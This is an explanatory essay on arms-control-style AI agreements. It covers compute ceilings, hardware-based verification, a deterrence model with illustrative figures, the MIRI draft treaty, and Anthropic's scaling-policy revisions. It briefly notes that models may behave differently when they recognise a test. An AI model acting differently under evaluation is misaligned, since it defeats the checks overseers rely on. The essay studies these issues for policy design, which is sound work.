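# Incentives and independent review in arms-control-style AI agreements

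## What these agreements limit, and the two ways they can fail

In an arms-control-style AI agreement, rivals accept limits on how they build or use artificial intelligence, provided that the others accept the same limits and that each can check on the rest. The model is Cold War treaties such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. In AI, the rivals could be states or the few companies that build the most capable models. A state or company bound by the agreement is a party to it, and verification is how parties check whether the others are keeping the agreement.

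Inspectors can count missiles, but much of what an AI agreement would have to cover is harder to count, and some of it can be assessed only through human judgment.

### What an agreement could limit

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train an AI model, is the easiest candidate to count. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token of training data (a token is roughly a word fragment), so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A treaty could set a ceiling, and the parties could compare a model's total with it. They could still disagree about what to count, such as the further rounds of training that follow the main one, but they could settle most of those disagreements when they draft the treaty.

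An agreement could instead limit deployment, meaning who may use a finished model and for what. Outsiders can easily see a public release, but they can't easily see how a developer uses a model internally. Deployment limits usually depend on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model requires a stated safeguard or a halt. Some AI companies have written such thresholds for themselves, and a later section examines Anthropic's. A deployment limit may also require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators of nuclear plants and oil platforms already demand this kind of argument. Both thresholds and safety cases require someone to interpret test results.

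Research is even harder to limit. The parties might agree to avoid certain training methods, but a few people can pursue a method on modest hardware, and the same experiment may make models both safer and more capable. Limiting automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce the next AI system, is similarly difficult. The reason to limit it is that progress could outrun anyone's ability to check it. But if a model writes most of the code and engineers approve it, honest observers may disagree about whether the work is automated or is human work done with good tools.

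These agreements face a recurring trade-off between limiting compute and limiting abilities. Compute is easy to measure, but it is only an indirect measure of danger, since better methods can produce more ability from the same amount of compute. Abilities are closer to what the parties fear, but they are far more open to interpretation.

### Why rivals might want one

Two developers may race even though both would prefer to go slowly, because neither wants to be the only one that slows down. Game theorists describe two versions of this problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing while the other holds back, so a promise alone does little to restrain them and the agreement needs penalties. In a stag hunt, each side likes mutual restraint best and races only out of fear that the other will, so good information about the other may be enough. Which one fits AI depends largely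 on how dangerous the parties think the technology is. A government has little reason to want to win alone if it expects an uncontrolled system to harm its maker as much as anyone else.

Neither version requires the parties to like each other. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), an opinion article by a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes this point against the common advice to rebuild trust before cooperating. Dong argues that Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellite images and on-site inspection because trust was missing. For AI, Dong similarly wants tests that third parties can repeat, tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about the model itself.

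A tamper-evident record can establish that a model took a certain action in a test, but people must still judge whether that action amounts to a dangerous ability. Dong concedes that where to place red lines will remain contentious, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The article also acknowledges distrust of those who now do the judging. Beijing sees an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, and Washington gets little reassurance from a safety pledge that no outsider can check.

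The two governments may not want a real limit at present. In remarks reported by the American broadcaster VOA in the autumn of 2026, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That gives the United States a lead to protect and China hope of taking it.

### Cheating and misreading

Suppose two parties promise to stop training a model if a test shows it can break into a protected computer network without human help. Each runs the test twenty times.

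Party A's model gets in eleven times. A's managers delete the records and report that it never succeeded. Party B's model gets in three times. In one case an engineer had restarted a frozen program halfway through, in another the network had an unintended password fault, and B's staff put the third down to luck. B sends all twenty records to the other party, reports that the test does not show an ability to break in unaided, and continues training.

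A's action is defection, a knowing and deliberate breach of an agreement. B has an ambiguous result, a measurement or research finding that competent people can read as showing either compliance or breach, or either safety or danger. If B's staff leaned towards the answer that let them continue, they made a motivated reading, which is an interpretation of an ambiguous result that favours the reader's interest but that the reader believes is fair. The consequences may be equally bad, because in both cases a model's training continues when perhaps it should have stopped.

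A penalty for breach directly affects A's decision. Before deleting the records, A's managers can weigh what they gain by carrying on against what they lose if the truth comes out. That loss counts for more as the detection probability (the chance that somebody finds and penalises the breach) rises. The next section works through this calculation. B doesn't make it, because B believes there is no breach to find.

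Whether B is penalized depends on who decides that a breach has occurred. If B decides, the penalty has no effect. If the rival decides, its own interest will lead it to treat three successes in twenty as proof. B then faces a high risk of a false alarm (a finding of breach against a party that kept the agreement) and will attribute any adverse finding to hostility.

The remaining possibility is independent review, in which people who gain nothing from a particular answer judge the evidence. If a penalty depends on their decision, B has a practical reason to ask how an outsider would read the three intrusions before settling on its own reading. So a penalty can influence even a sincere party if somebody else interprets the evidence. But a party that fears an adverse ruling on unclear evidence also has a reason to test less often or less thoroughly, unless the agreement prescribes the tests.

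### Motivated reasoning

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of the experimental literature, the psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account of how people bend evidence without lying. She distinguished between accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, and directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer.

On this account, people with a directional goal try to be reasonable and to assemble a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. But the goal has already affected, without their noticing, which memories come to mind, which rules of inference they apply and how hard they look for faults in a piece of evidence. They therefore keep what Kunda, borrowing a phrase from other psychologists, called an "illusion of objectivity". People reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a respectable justification for it,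 and overwhelming evidence will force most of them to give it up. B's engineers would have plenty of room to justify the conclusion they want after three successes in twenty, but very little after eleven.

In one of Kunda's own experiments, included in the review, participants read an article saying that caffeine posed a health risk to women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it presented the risk as serious. Men showed no such difference. The comparison with men helps address a rival explanation, which Kunda took seriously, that apparent bias often comes from different prior beliefs rather than from wishes. Men who drink a lot of coffee presumably hold much the same beliefs about it as women who do, but the men in this experiment had no reason to want the article to be wrong.

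Lying is different because a liar states something they don't believe, and so has something to conceal. Party A lied and had to delete its records. Inspectors who are good at finding hidden evidence may well catch it, but that skill won't help with Party B, which had nothing to conceal and sent everything. The two cases can be hard to tell apart from outside, since a cheat who gets caught will claim an honest difference of opinion. An agreement is therefore poorly designed if it works only when someone can tell what the other side really believes.

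Kunda's account concerns individuals, so applying it to governments and companies is an inference. Organisations can correct individual bias, for instance by giving an internal critic real standing, but they can also produce bias where no individual has any. If five analysts read a result fairly but reach different conclusions, and a manager passes the most convenient one upward, the party's overall reading is motivated even though each analyst was honest.

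### What exists in December 2026

As of October 2026, there appears to be no binding international limit on the development of advanced AI (the White House accord with AI companies, discussed under outside review, is voluntary). The United States and China held a first round of dialogue on AI in September, within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are a few sentences long. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026". The White House did not define an incident, as Stan observed in *US and China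 agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Stan also reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned against any "drift toward global governance".

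There seems to be no public confirmation that the November exchange took place, or of any result. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), and a preview on a Taiwanese news site, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as the 27th. Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Bessent's own account was loosely worded. He referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions" in a single sentence, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that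 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Czech news portal volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asked whether a commander may approve an operation as a whole or must confirm every strike. The two armies could give opposite answers and each sincerely claim to be keeping the agreement.

### Five questions for every case

The cases that follow come from AI, arms control, whaling, pollution control and the laboratory. The same five questions apply to each.

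1. Who appoints and pays the reviewer? If a reviewer depends on a party for the next contract, the reviewer gains from a particular answer, and the review is independent in name only.

2. What may the reviewer see? In the example above, a reviewer with all twenty records could dispute B's explanations one by one. A reviewer with only B's summary could do little more than believe it or not.

3. Was the rule fixed in advance? A rule fixed in advance is a procedure, agreed before the data arrive, that turns results into a decision. Had the parties agreed that three successes in twenty count as an ability, and that a restarted program makes no difference, B's engineers would have had nothing left to interpret.

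4. Who bears the burden of proof? The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is unclear. If B must show that its model is safe, three doubtful intrusions stop the training; if the rival must show that the model is dangerous, the training goes on.

5. What follows from an adverse finding? It may trigger an automatic halt or a fine, or it may go to a committee on which the party concerned has a vote. Sometimes nothing follows at all, and the party is free to publish its disagreement and continue.

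## A treaty limit on training compute: when secret cheating does not pay

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an AI treaty article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI, an American organisation, expects superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) to end in catastrophe if it is built with present methods. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The researchers concede that the political will for this does not exist. The draft is still a good test of deterrence because it contains specific numbers, inspection rules and penalties.

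### The limits

Under the draft, no party may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Post-training, or further training after a model's main run, is limited to 10²³ FLOP. The lower limit is meant for existing models. Developers have released many of them publicly and nobody can recall them, but a treaty can still forbid large modifications. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. Developers must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and open their code and data to the agreement's secretariat, the Coalition Technical Body. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must then approve each run in writing.

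These ceilings are low. The example model in the previous section would exceed the main ceiling sixfold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They would have preferred to limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They also left a wide margin for better training methods. By one estimate they cite, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three every year, so the draft also restricts research into more efficient training.

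The limits have not changed since. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, repeats all three figures. The version that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published in conference proceedings in July keeps the main ceiling, the reporting level and the limit on chips described below.

Two drafting choices leave a developer less to argue about. The parties must count operations as either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual total, whichever is higher. And if a developer breaks the limits without authorisation, the other parties may assume that it was trying to build superintelligence, whatever it says it intended, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

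### How a breach would come to light

Software is easy to copy and hide, so the draft bases verification on hardware. It measures computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Each government must place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a facility that it declares to the secretariat. It must compile a register of these chips within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The secretariat also tracks new chips from the factory onwards. This is practical because the supply chain is narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features.

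Inside a declared data centre, inspectors could use cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun a sample of the declared work to check that it gives the declared result. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables alone could rule out a large training run. Chips that report on their own use would make some of these checks unnecessary, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take another two to five years. For undeclared sites, the parties would depend on satellites, intelligence services, whistleblowers with a right to asylum, and challenge inspections. In a challenge inspection, a government must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. Each party would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

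Two 2025 surveys of verification methods support the general approach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identifies six largely independent ways to verify compliance, ranging from security features in the chips to whistleblower programmes. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack and colleagues, covers similar methods. Both describe what governments could build, and much of the equipment still needs development.

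The chance that somebody would find a forbidden run depends on its size. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴. At the same speed, about 390 of them would reach the ceiling in a month. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 such chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. A party might therefore get away with going slightly over the limit, but to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a month it would need some 39,000 chips, along with a building and power supply large enough to run them.

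### The deterrence condition

Whether cheating pays depends on seven quantities:

- V, the value of belonging to the agreement
- C, the cost of complying with it
- G, the gain from cheating
- H, the cost of hiding the breach
- F, the penalty, including sanctions and lost hardware or markets
- p, the chance that a cheating party receives the penalty
- q, the chance that an honest party receives it because of a false alarm

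A party can join and comply, join and cheat, or stay out. If staying out counts as zero, the expected results are:

- comply: V − C − qF
- cheat: V + G − H − pF
- stay out: 0

Complying beats cheating when V − C − qF is greater than V + G − H − pF. V appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

(p − q)F > G + C − H.

The left side is the extra penalty a party can expect if it cheats. The right side is the direct gain from cheating plus the saved cost of compliance, minus the cost of concealment. V has dropped out because a party that cheats secretly keeps the benefits of membership. Those benefits deter cheating only if a party loses them when caught, and that loss should then be counted in F.

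Membership must also be worth having, which requires

V − C − qF > 0.

The penalty needs to be large enough to deter cheats but small enough for honest parties to accept, because they may suffer it by mistake.

An author who claims no formal training in game theory posted a worked example of this calculation online in August 2026. The figures are purely illustrative: V is 0.48, C is 0.20, G is 0.35, H is 0.10, p is 0.50 and q is 0.06. The unit could be billions of euros or anything else, since only the proportions matter. Cheating brings 0.35 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.45, and the difference between p and q is 0.44, so the penalty must exceed 0.45 / 0.44, or 1.02. An honest member has 0.48 − 0.20 = 0.28 to lose, so the penalty must stay below 0.28 / 0.06, or 4.67. That is a comfortable range. It shrinks quickly as cheats become harder to catch:

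| Chance that a cheat is penalised (p) | Smallest penalty that deters | Largest penalty an honest party accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.02 | 4.67 |
| 0.30 | 1.88 | 4.67 |
| 0.20 | 3.21 | 4.67 |
| 0.16 | 4.50 | 4.67 |
| 0.15 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

Below a p of about 0.156, no penalty works. Any penalty heavy enough to stop a cheat would also keep honest parties from joining.

That number comes from rearranging the two conditions. A workable penalty exists only if p / q is greater than (V + G − H) / (V − C), which here is 0.73 / 0.28, or about 2.6. A cheat must therefore be at least 2.6 times as likely to receive the penalty as an honest party. Reducing false alarms helps as much as improving detection. If q doubles to 0.12, the minimum workable p also doubles, to about 0.31.

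The value of membership in turn depends on who else has joined. In the August example, V is 0.80 when the agreement covers all the relevant AI capacity and falls in proportion to coverage, so it is 0.48 at 60 percent. With a penalty of 1.46, joining is no longer worthwhile once coverage falls below 36 percent. This makes the first members the hardest to recruit. In a reply to critics who worried about countries outside the agreement, MIRI proposed offering members access to shared computing clusters and help with costs, and imposing chip embargoes and import bans on AI services on countries that stay out. Either approach would raise the upper limit on workable penalties.

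### Inspection games

Mathematicians have studied such problems, called inspection games, since the early 1960s. In these games, an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break a rule and does not want to be caught.

Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who can examine only some of a series of events, such as items off a production line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. Dresher worked out how the inspector should choose among them, given the number of inspections and the number of events. For example, if the inspector always visits the largest tremors, a cheat will test small bombs, so the choice must be unpredictable. If the inspector picks at random, the chance of visiting the one caused by a test is the number of inspections divided by the number of tremors.

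Governments were arguing about such a number at the time. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year while the United States asked for seven, according to *Proving the Negative*, an essay on AI verification by Daley (2026), a professor at Canada's Western University. Suppose seismographs had left 20 unexplained tremors a year. Three inspections would catch a single secret test with a probability of at most 0.15, and seven with at most 0.35. If the other figures in the August example applied, an acceptable penalty could deter a cheat if there were seven inspections, but not if there were three. Neither government appears to have done a calculation like this. Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

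*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. An inspector can make the same two kinds of error as a statistician, raising a false alarm or missing a real breach. But the inspected party, unlike a hypothesis, chooses its behaviour with the test in mind. The inspector therefore aims to make legal behaviour the better choice, and catching cheats is a means to that end.

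This also means that a treaty cannot set p and q independently. Suppose inspectors use unexplained power consumption as a sign of hidden training. If they raise the alarm at a lower reading, they will catch more cheats but also falsely accuse more operators. Say p rises from 0.50 to 0.70 and q from 0.06 to 0.15. The smallest effective penalty falls from 1.02 to 0.82, but the largest acceptable one falls from 4.67 to 1.87. Only better evidence improves both error rates at once. With ambiguous evidence, inspectors must choose between letting cheats go and punishing the innocent.

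*Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* examines how an agency should divide its inspectors between two countries to deter both. If each additional inspector contributes less than the one before, the agency should spread them evenly. If a small team finds almost nothing and only a large one is effective, the agency should send all its inspectors to one country, chosen at random. The search for hidden clusters of a few hundred chips may well fit the second case, since a handful of inspectors could search a large country for years without finding one. But two great powers would be unlikely to accept a random choice that left one of them uninspected.

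### Is the race a stag hunt?

So far we have assumed that G is positive, meaning that a party gains by secretly breaking the limit while its rival keeps it. That assumption may be wrong. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, argues that a race to superintelligence may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma.

His example uses three made-up risks of human extinction. If your country builds superintelligence and the rival doesn't, the risk is 50 percent. If the rival builds it first, the risk is 60 percent. If both go slowly, it is 10 percent. When the rival is racing, you have good reason to race too, since building it first lowers the risk and lets you lead the world. But when the rival is holding back, racing adds 40 percentage points of risk, and leading the world may not be worth that. Both sides can then keep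 holding back without any penalty, as long as each expects the other to do the same.

Small changes in a party's risk estimate or values can move it from restraint to rushing. Suppose, using illustrative values that are not Carlsmith's, that a party values a future it leads at 1, a shared future at 0.6 and extinction at 0. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and rushing while the rival holds back is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.50. The party prefers restraint, and G is slightly negative. If the party reads the safety evidence more hopefully and puts the risk of rushing at 30 percent, rushing is worth 0.70 and the party prefers to rush. Any estimate below 46 percent, only four points under Carlsmith's figure, is enough to change its preference. A party that valued a shared future at 0.5 would prefer to rush even at his 50 percent, because restraint would then be worth only 0.45.

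A hopeful reading of the evidence can therefore turn a stag hunt into a race. Carlsmith acknowledges that the players may hold false beliefs. He notes that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may race whatever the others do, and may not even want an agreement under which everyone slows down.

A penalty can still deter a party that underestimates the danger, as long as that party has joined the treaty. It knows that a secret training run would be a breach, and it can compare the expected penalty with the 0.16 it hopes to gain. Its optimism has increased G, so deterring it takes a heavier penalty or better detection.

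### Who imposes the penalty?

In the deterrence condition, p is the chance that a cheat suffers the penalty, which may be much lower than the chance of discovery. The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in "After Detection—What?", a 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*, that a government planning a breach will consider how the injured party would respond after discovering it. The injured party may do very little, because a strong reaction would hurt it too and because leaders who signed an agreement dislike admitting that it has failed. Germany's rearmament in the 1930s broke the Treaty of Versailles fairly openly, and Britain and France mostly tolerated it.

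Suppose inspectors find nine in ten breaches, but the parties penalise only one in six of those found. Then p is 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.15. With the figures above, that is too low for any penalty to deter cheating. Spending more on satellites would barely help, because inspectors already find most breaches.

Under the draft, an Executive Council decides whether a party has broken the agreement, and may then demand more monitoring, require the party to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. The council initially has two members, the United States and China, and can take such decisions only by consensus. The articles on the council and on disputes contain no exception for an accused member. Either country could therefore block a finding against itself, which is a weakness in the draft. The same weakness affects challenge inspections, which also need the council's consensus.

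Scher and colleagues modelled those inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention puts the burden on opponents of an inspection, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Even with that rule, no member appears ever to have requested such an inspection. An AI agreement could adopt the same default or take away the accused party's vote. If it took away the vote, the council would need more than two members, because otherwise the accuser would decide alone.

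Some of the draft's sanctions can take effect without a council decision. Either country's inspector can refuse to approve a run. The secretariat can order a developer to pause a run that looks dangerous, although a council member may veto the order. Any state with credible evidence of a serious breach may take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, these come after trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans. The council reviews them afterwards, again by consensus, so a council member that attacked without good reason could veto its own condemnation.

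Such threats may be believable against a small country, but they are much less so between two nuclear powers. F is close to zero if each side thinks the other will never strike. It is enormous if each side takes the threat seriously, and so is the harm from a false alarm. At a penalty of 10 on the scale used above, an honest party would expect to lose 0.60 through mistakes alone, more than the 0.48 that membership is worth. Intermediate penalties would deter better. Daley suggests that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated responses, such as closer inspection and then suspending access to each other's markets.

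Inspectors also have to detect cheating early. Daley points out that if they discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they have provided "information, not a warning". The draft's deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, with five days for an accused party to explain itself and 24 hours to admit inspectors. But a month-long run on 390 chips leaves little time for delay. If inspectors are too late, the cheat gets G before F is imposed and keeps the model whatever the penalty.

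### What inspection gives away

More inspection is the obvious response to a low p, but states rarely agree to it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have a well-known explanation, which Daley applies to AI. Access that lets one side check the other's compliance also reveals the other's vulnerabilities, which the inspecting side may exploit in a later crisis. The problem is greatest where satellite images show too little and where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building.

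Missile silos are large, fixed and visible from above, so inspection reveals comparatively little. A fermenter in a biotechnology plant can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector has to go inside and examine the process to find out which. A large AI data centre has features of both. Its power supply is hard to hide, but the same machines may serve a commercial chatbot in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon. To confirm that a run stayed below a threshold, an inspector might need to know how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they are. A rival could also use this information to learn how fast the country could mobilise its computing power in an emergency.

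In the deterrence condition, this raises C, the cost of compliance. Suppose tighter inspection raises p from 0.50 to 0.70 but exposes so many secrets that C doubles from 0.20 to 0.40. The smallest effective penalty stays at about 1.02, while the largest acceptable one falls from 4.67 to 1.33. If C reaches 0.48, honest parties will not join at any penalty, however good the inspectors are. Daley thinks this can become a cycle. A state that fears spying restricts access, the resulting uncertainty gives opponents of the agreement a reason to demand stricter verification, and stricter verification means more spying.

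His remedy, which he calls filterability, is to design monitoring so that information about compliance can be separated from everything else, and the inspected state can check what inspectors collected and kept. He concedes that nobody has shown this to work against a determined government. The MIRI draft contains some similar protections. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from a training site, and military data centres may have less intrusive arrangements. But the draft also obliges the secretariat to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments so that each can reach its own conclusions. That would reassure each government about the other's compliance, but it would also give its intelligence service a steady supply of material. Either military seems unlikely to accept this without large exemptions, which would lower p again.

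### Would China join in order to cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control entirely in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article in an American defence-policy journal. They believe Beijing favours it because it "intends to cheat". They argue that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies ignored it. They cite China's record on trade agreements as evidence, and compare its likely behaviour with Germany's under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's during the Cold War.

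In the deterrence condition, this charge amounts to saying that p differs between the two parties. Suppose the penalty is 2, p is 0.50 for the United States and 0.10 for China, and the other figures are the same as before. Honest membership would be worth 0.16 to either party, while cheating would be worth −0.27 to the United States and 0.53 to China. The same treaty would therefore deter the United States from cheating but not China.

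A treaty could still work. Enforcement can't depend on each country's own legal system, which is why verification exists. Under the MIRI draft, an on-site American inspector would have to sign off on any declared Chinese training run, and American intelligence would look for undeclared ones. The calculation already assumes that every party will cheat whenever it would benefit, so a bad record is a reason to demand a high p and to refuse a treaty that lacks one. Scher and colleagues also expect China to distrust the United States and assume it is hiding chips, which is why they reject voluntary declarations.

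Dodge and Hochberg also argue that verification is "almost impossible" with AI, because the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign without any change in an inventory. (According to their note, Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, and they edited it.) This is a serious objection to limits on how people use a model, but a weaker one to limits on training, because a large run needs chips and electricity in quantities that inspectors can measure. The article lists computing hours and electrical power among the things that no inspection or ceiling can govern, but they are among the easier ones to govern. The objection is stronger against limits on small runs and research. Scher and colleagues accept that a project on a new approach to AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

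China might also gain from a treaty without breaking it. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China is behind in both models and chips, and so benefits when everyone slows down. Averch (1963) raised a similar worry about the Soviet Union in *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control*, a study for the RAND Corporation. He warned that a Soviet Union seeking superiority might rationally join even an adequately inspected agreement if new weapons were about to make some of its existing forces superfluous. He added that such a rival might be hard to distinguish from one that simply wanted stability. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposal. Better inspection can't prevent that loss, so the treaty is worth less to the United States. Whether joining is still worthwhile depends on how dangerous Washington believes the race to be.

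China could also comply for a while, build up its chip industry and then leave. The draft has some safeguards against this. Sales of chip-making machines need the council's consensus, and the council may cap annual chip production so that nobody accumulates a stockpile. According to MIRI, a party that wants to withdraw must give twelve months' notice and cooperate while the others make sure it doesn't keep the means to build superintelligence. But a government that had decided to race would have little reason to cooperate, and the other parties would again face Iklé's question of what to do after detecting a violation.

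### A party that believes it is complying

All of this concerns a party that knows it is cheating. Suppose instead that a company takes a model from before the agreement and improves it by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes practice answers and is adjusted according to their quality. The company uses 8 × 10²² FLOP for the adjustments and 5 × 10²² for writing the answers. The draft's definition covers any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, the internal numbers adjusted in training. If writing the answers is part of that process, the total is 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and the company has broken the limit on post-training. If only the adjustments count, it is within the limit. The company's lawyers and engineers choose the second reading in good faith.

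The company sees itself as an honest party, so it expects a penalty only through a false alarm, with probability q, whether or not it goes ahead. The deterrent in the condition is (p − q)F, the extra expected penalty from cheating, and for this company that is zero however large F is. A larger F does affect the second condition, because the company has more to lose from what it would regard as a mistake. If F rises above 4.67, the company or its government has a reason to leave the agreement, and it will leave without having changed its interpretation. Experiments would be needed to test whether the prospect of an outside ruling would make that interpretation less biased.

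Drafters can settle this dispute by adding a sentence to the definitions. They can't do that for the draft's restrictions on research, which cover new training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". Under the draft, a division of the secretariat in which each party has a representative must judge what is significant and what leads towards superintelligence, often before anyone has tried the method at scale.

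## Anthropic's danger thresholds: a company reading its own test results

A treaty body deciding what counts as a significant step towards superintelligence would have little experience to draw on, but AI companies already make similar decisions about their own models. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has the longest public record of doing so. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary set of rules on which dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and what it does if it finds them. Anthropic writes the rules, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and stands to lose from unwelcome ones. If self-interest affects how a sincere party reads its evidence, Anthropic's record is a likely place to see that effect.

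### If-then commitments

The policy began as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer applies stated safeguards, or pauses if they aren't ready. For instance, if a model can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the developer won't release it without filters that block such help and security that makes the model hard to steal.

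People who disagree about AI can still agree on a rule like this, because someone who doubts that models will ever be that capable gives up nothing by promising to act if they are. The developer can also put off expensive precautions until a model is capable enough to need them.

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. He hoped mainly that companies would hurry to prepare safeguards to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had set themselves. He also hoped governments would later turn the practices into law, and to some extent they have. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks and note that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

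Early versions of the policy grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was the next level up. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels".

### Nine versions in under three years

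Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. Version 3.4, from July 2026, appears to be the latest.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First thresholds and safeguards, with a commitment to pause if the safeguards aren't ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; a general argument replaces tests named in advance |
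| 2.1 | March 2025 | AI research threshold split in two; new threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Pause commitment dropped; regular Risk Reports and a list of public safety goals added |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | AI research threshold reworded |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside review |
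| 3.3 | May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons reworded |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI research threshold reworded again |

Before Version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic named in advance the tests it would use to decide whether a model had reached a threshold. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company concluded that such tests might miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. In Version 2.0 it promised instead to make an affirmative case that each model was far enough from every threshold.

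Anthropic had given up a rule fixed in advance and taken on the burden of proof. That could have made the policy stricter, but Anthropic also judged whether its own proof was good enough.

Anthropic disclosed a problem with some of its own tests in its review of the policy's first year, which is on its public list of updates (Anthropic, 2026). The tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Gaps like these make a model look weaker than it is, but Anthropic judged that it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much.

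### The decision of May 2025

The burden of proof made a practical difference when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company applied ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the model would be of little help to someone trying to build a biological weapon, though it had not concluded that the model was dangerous.

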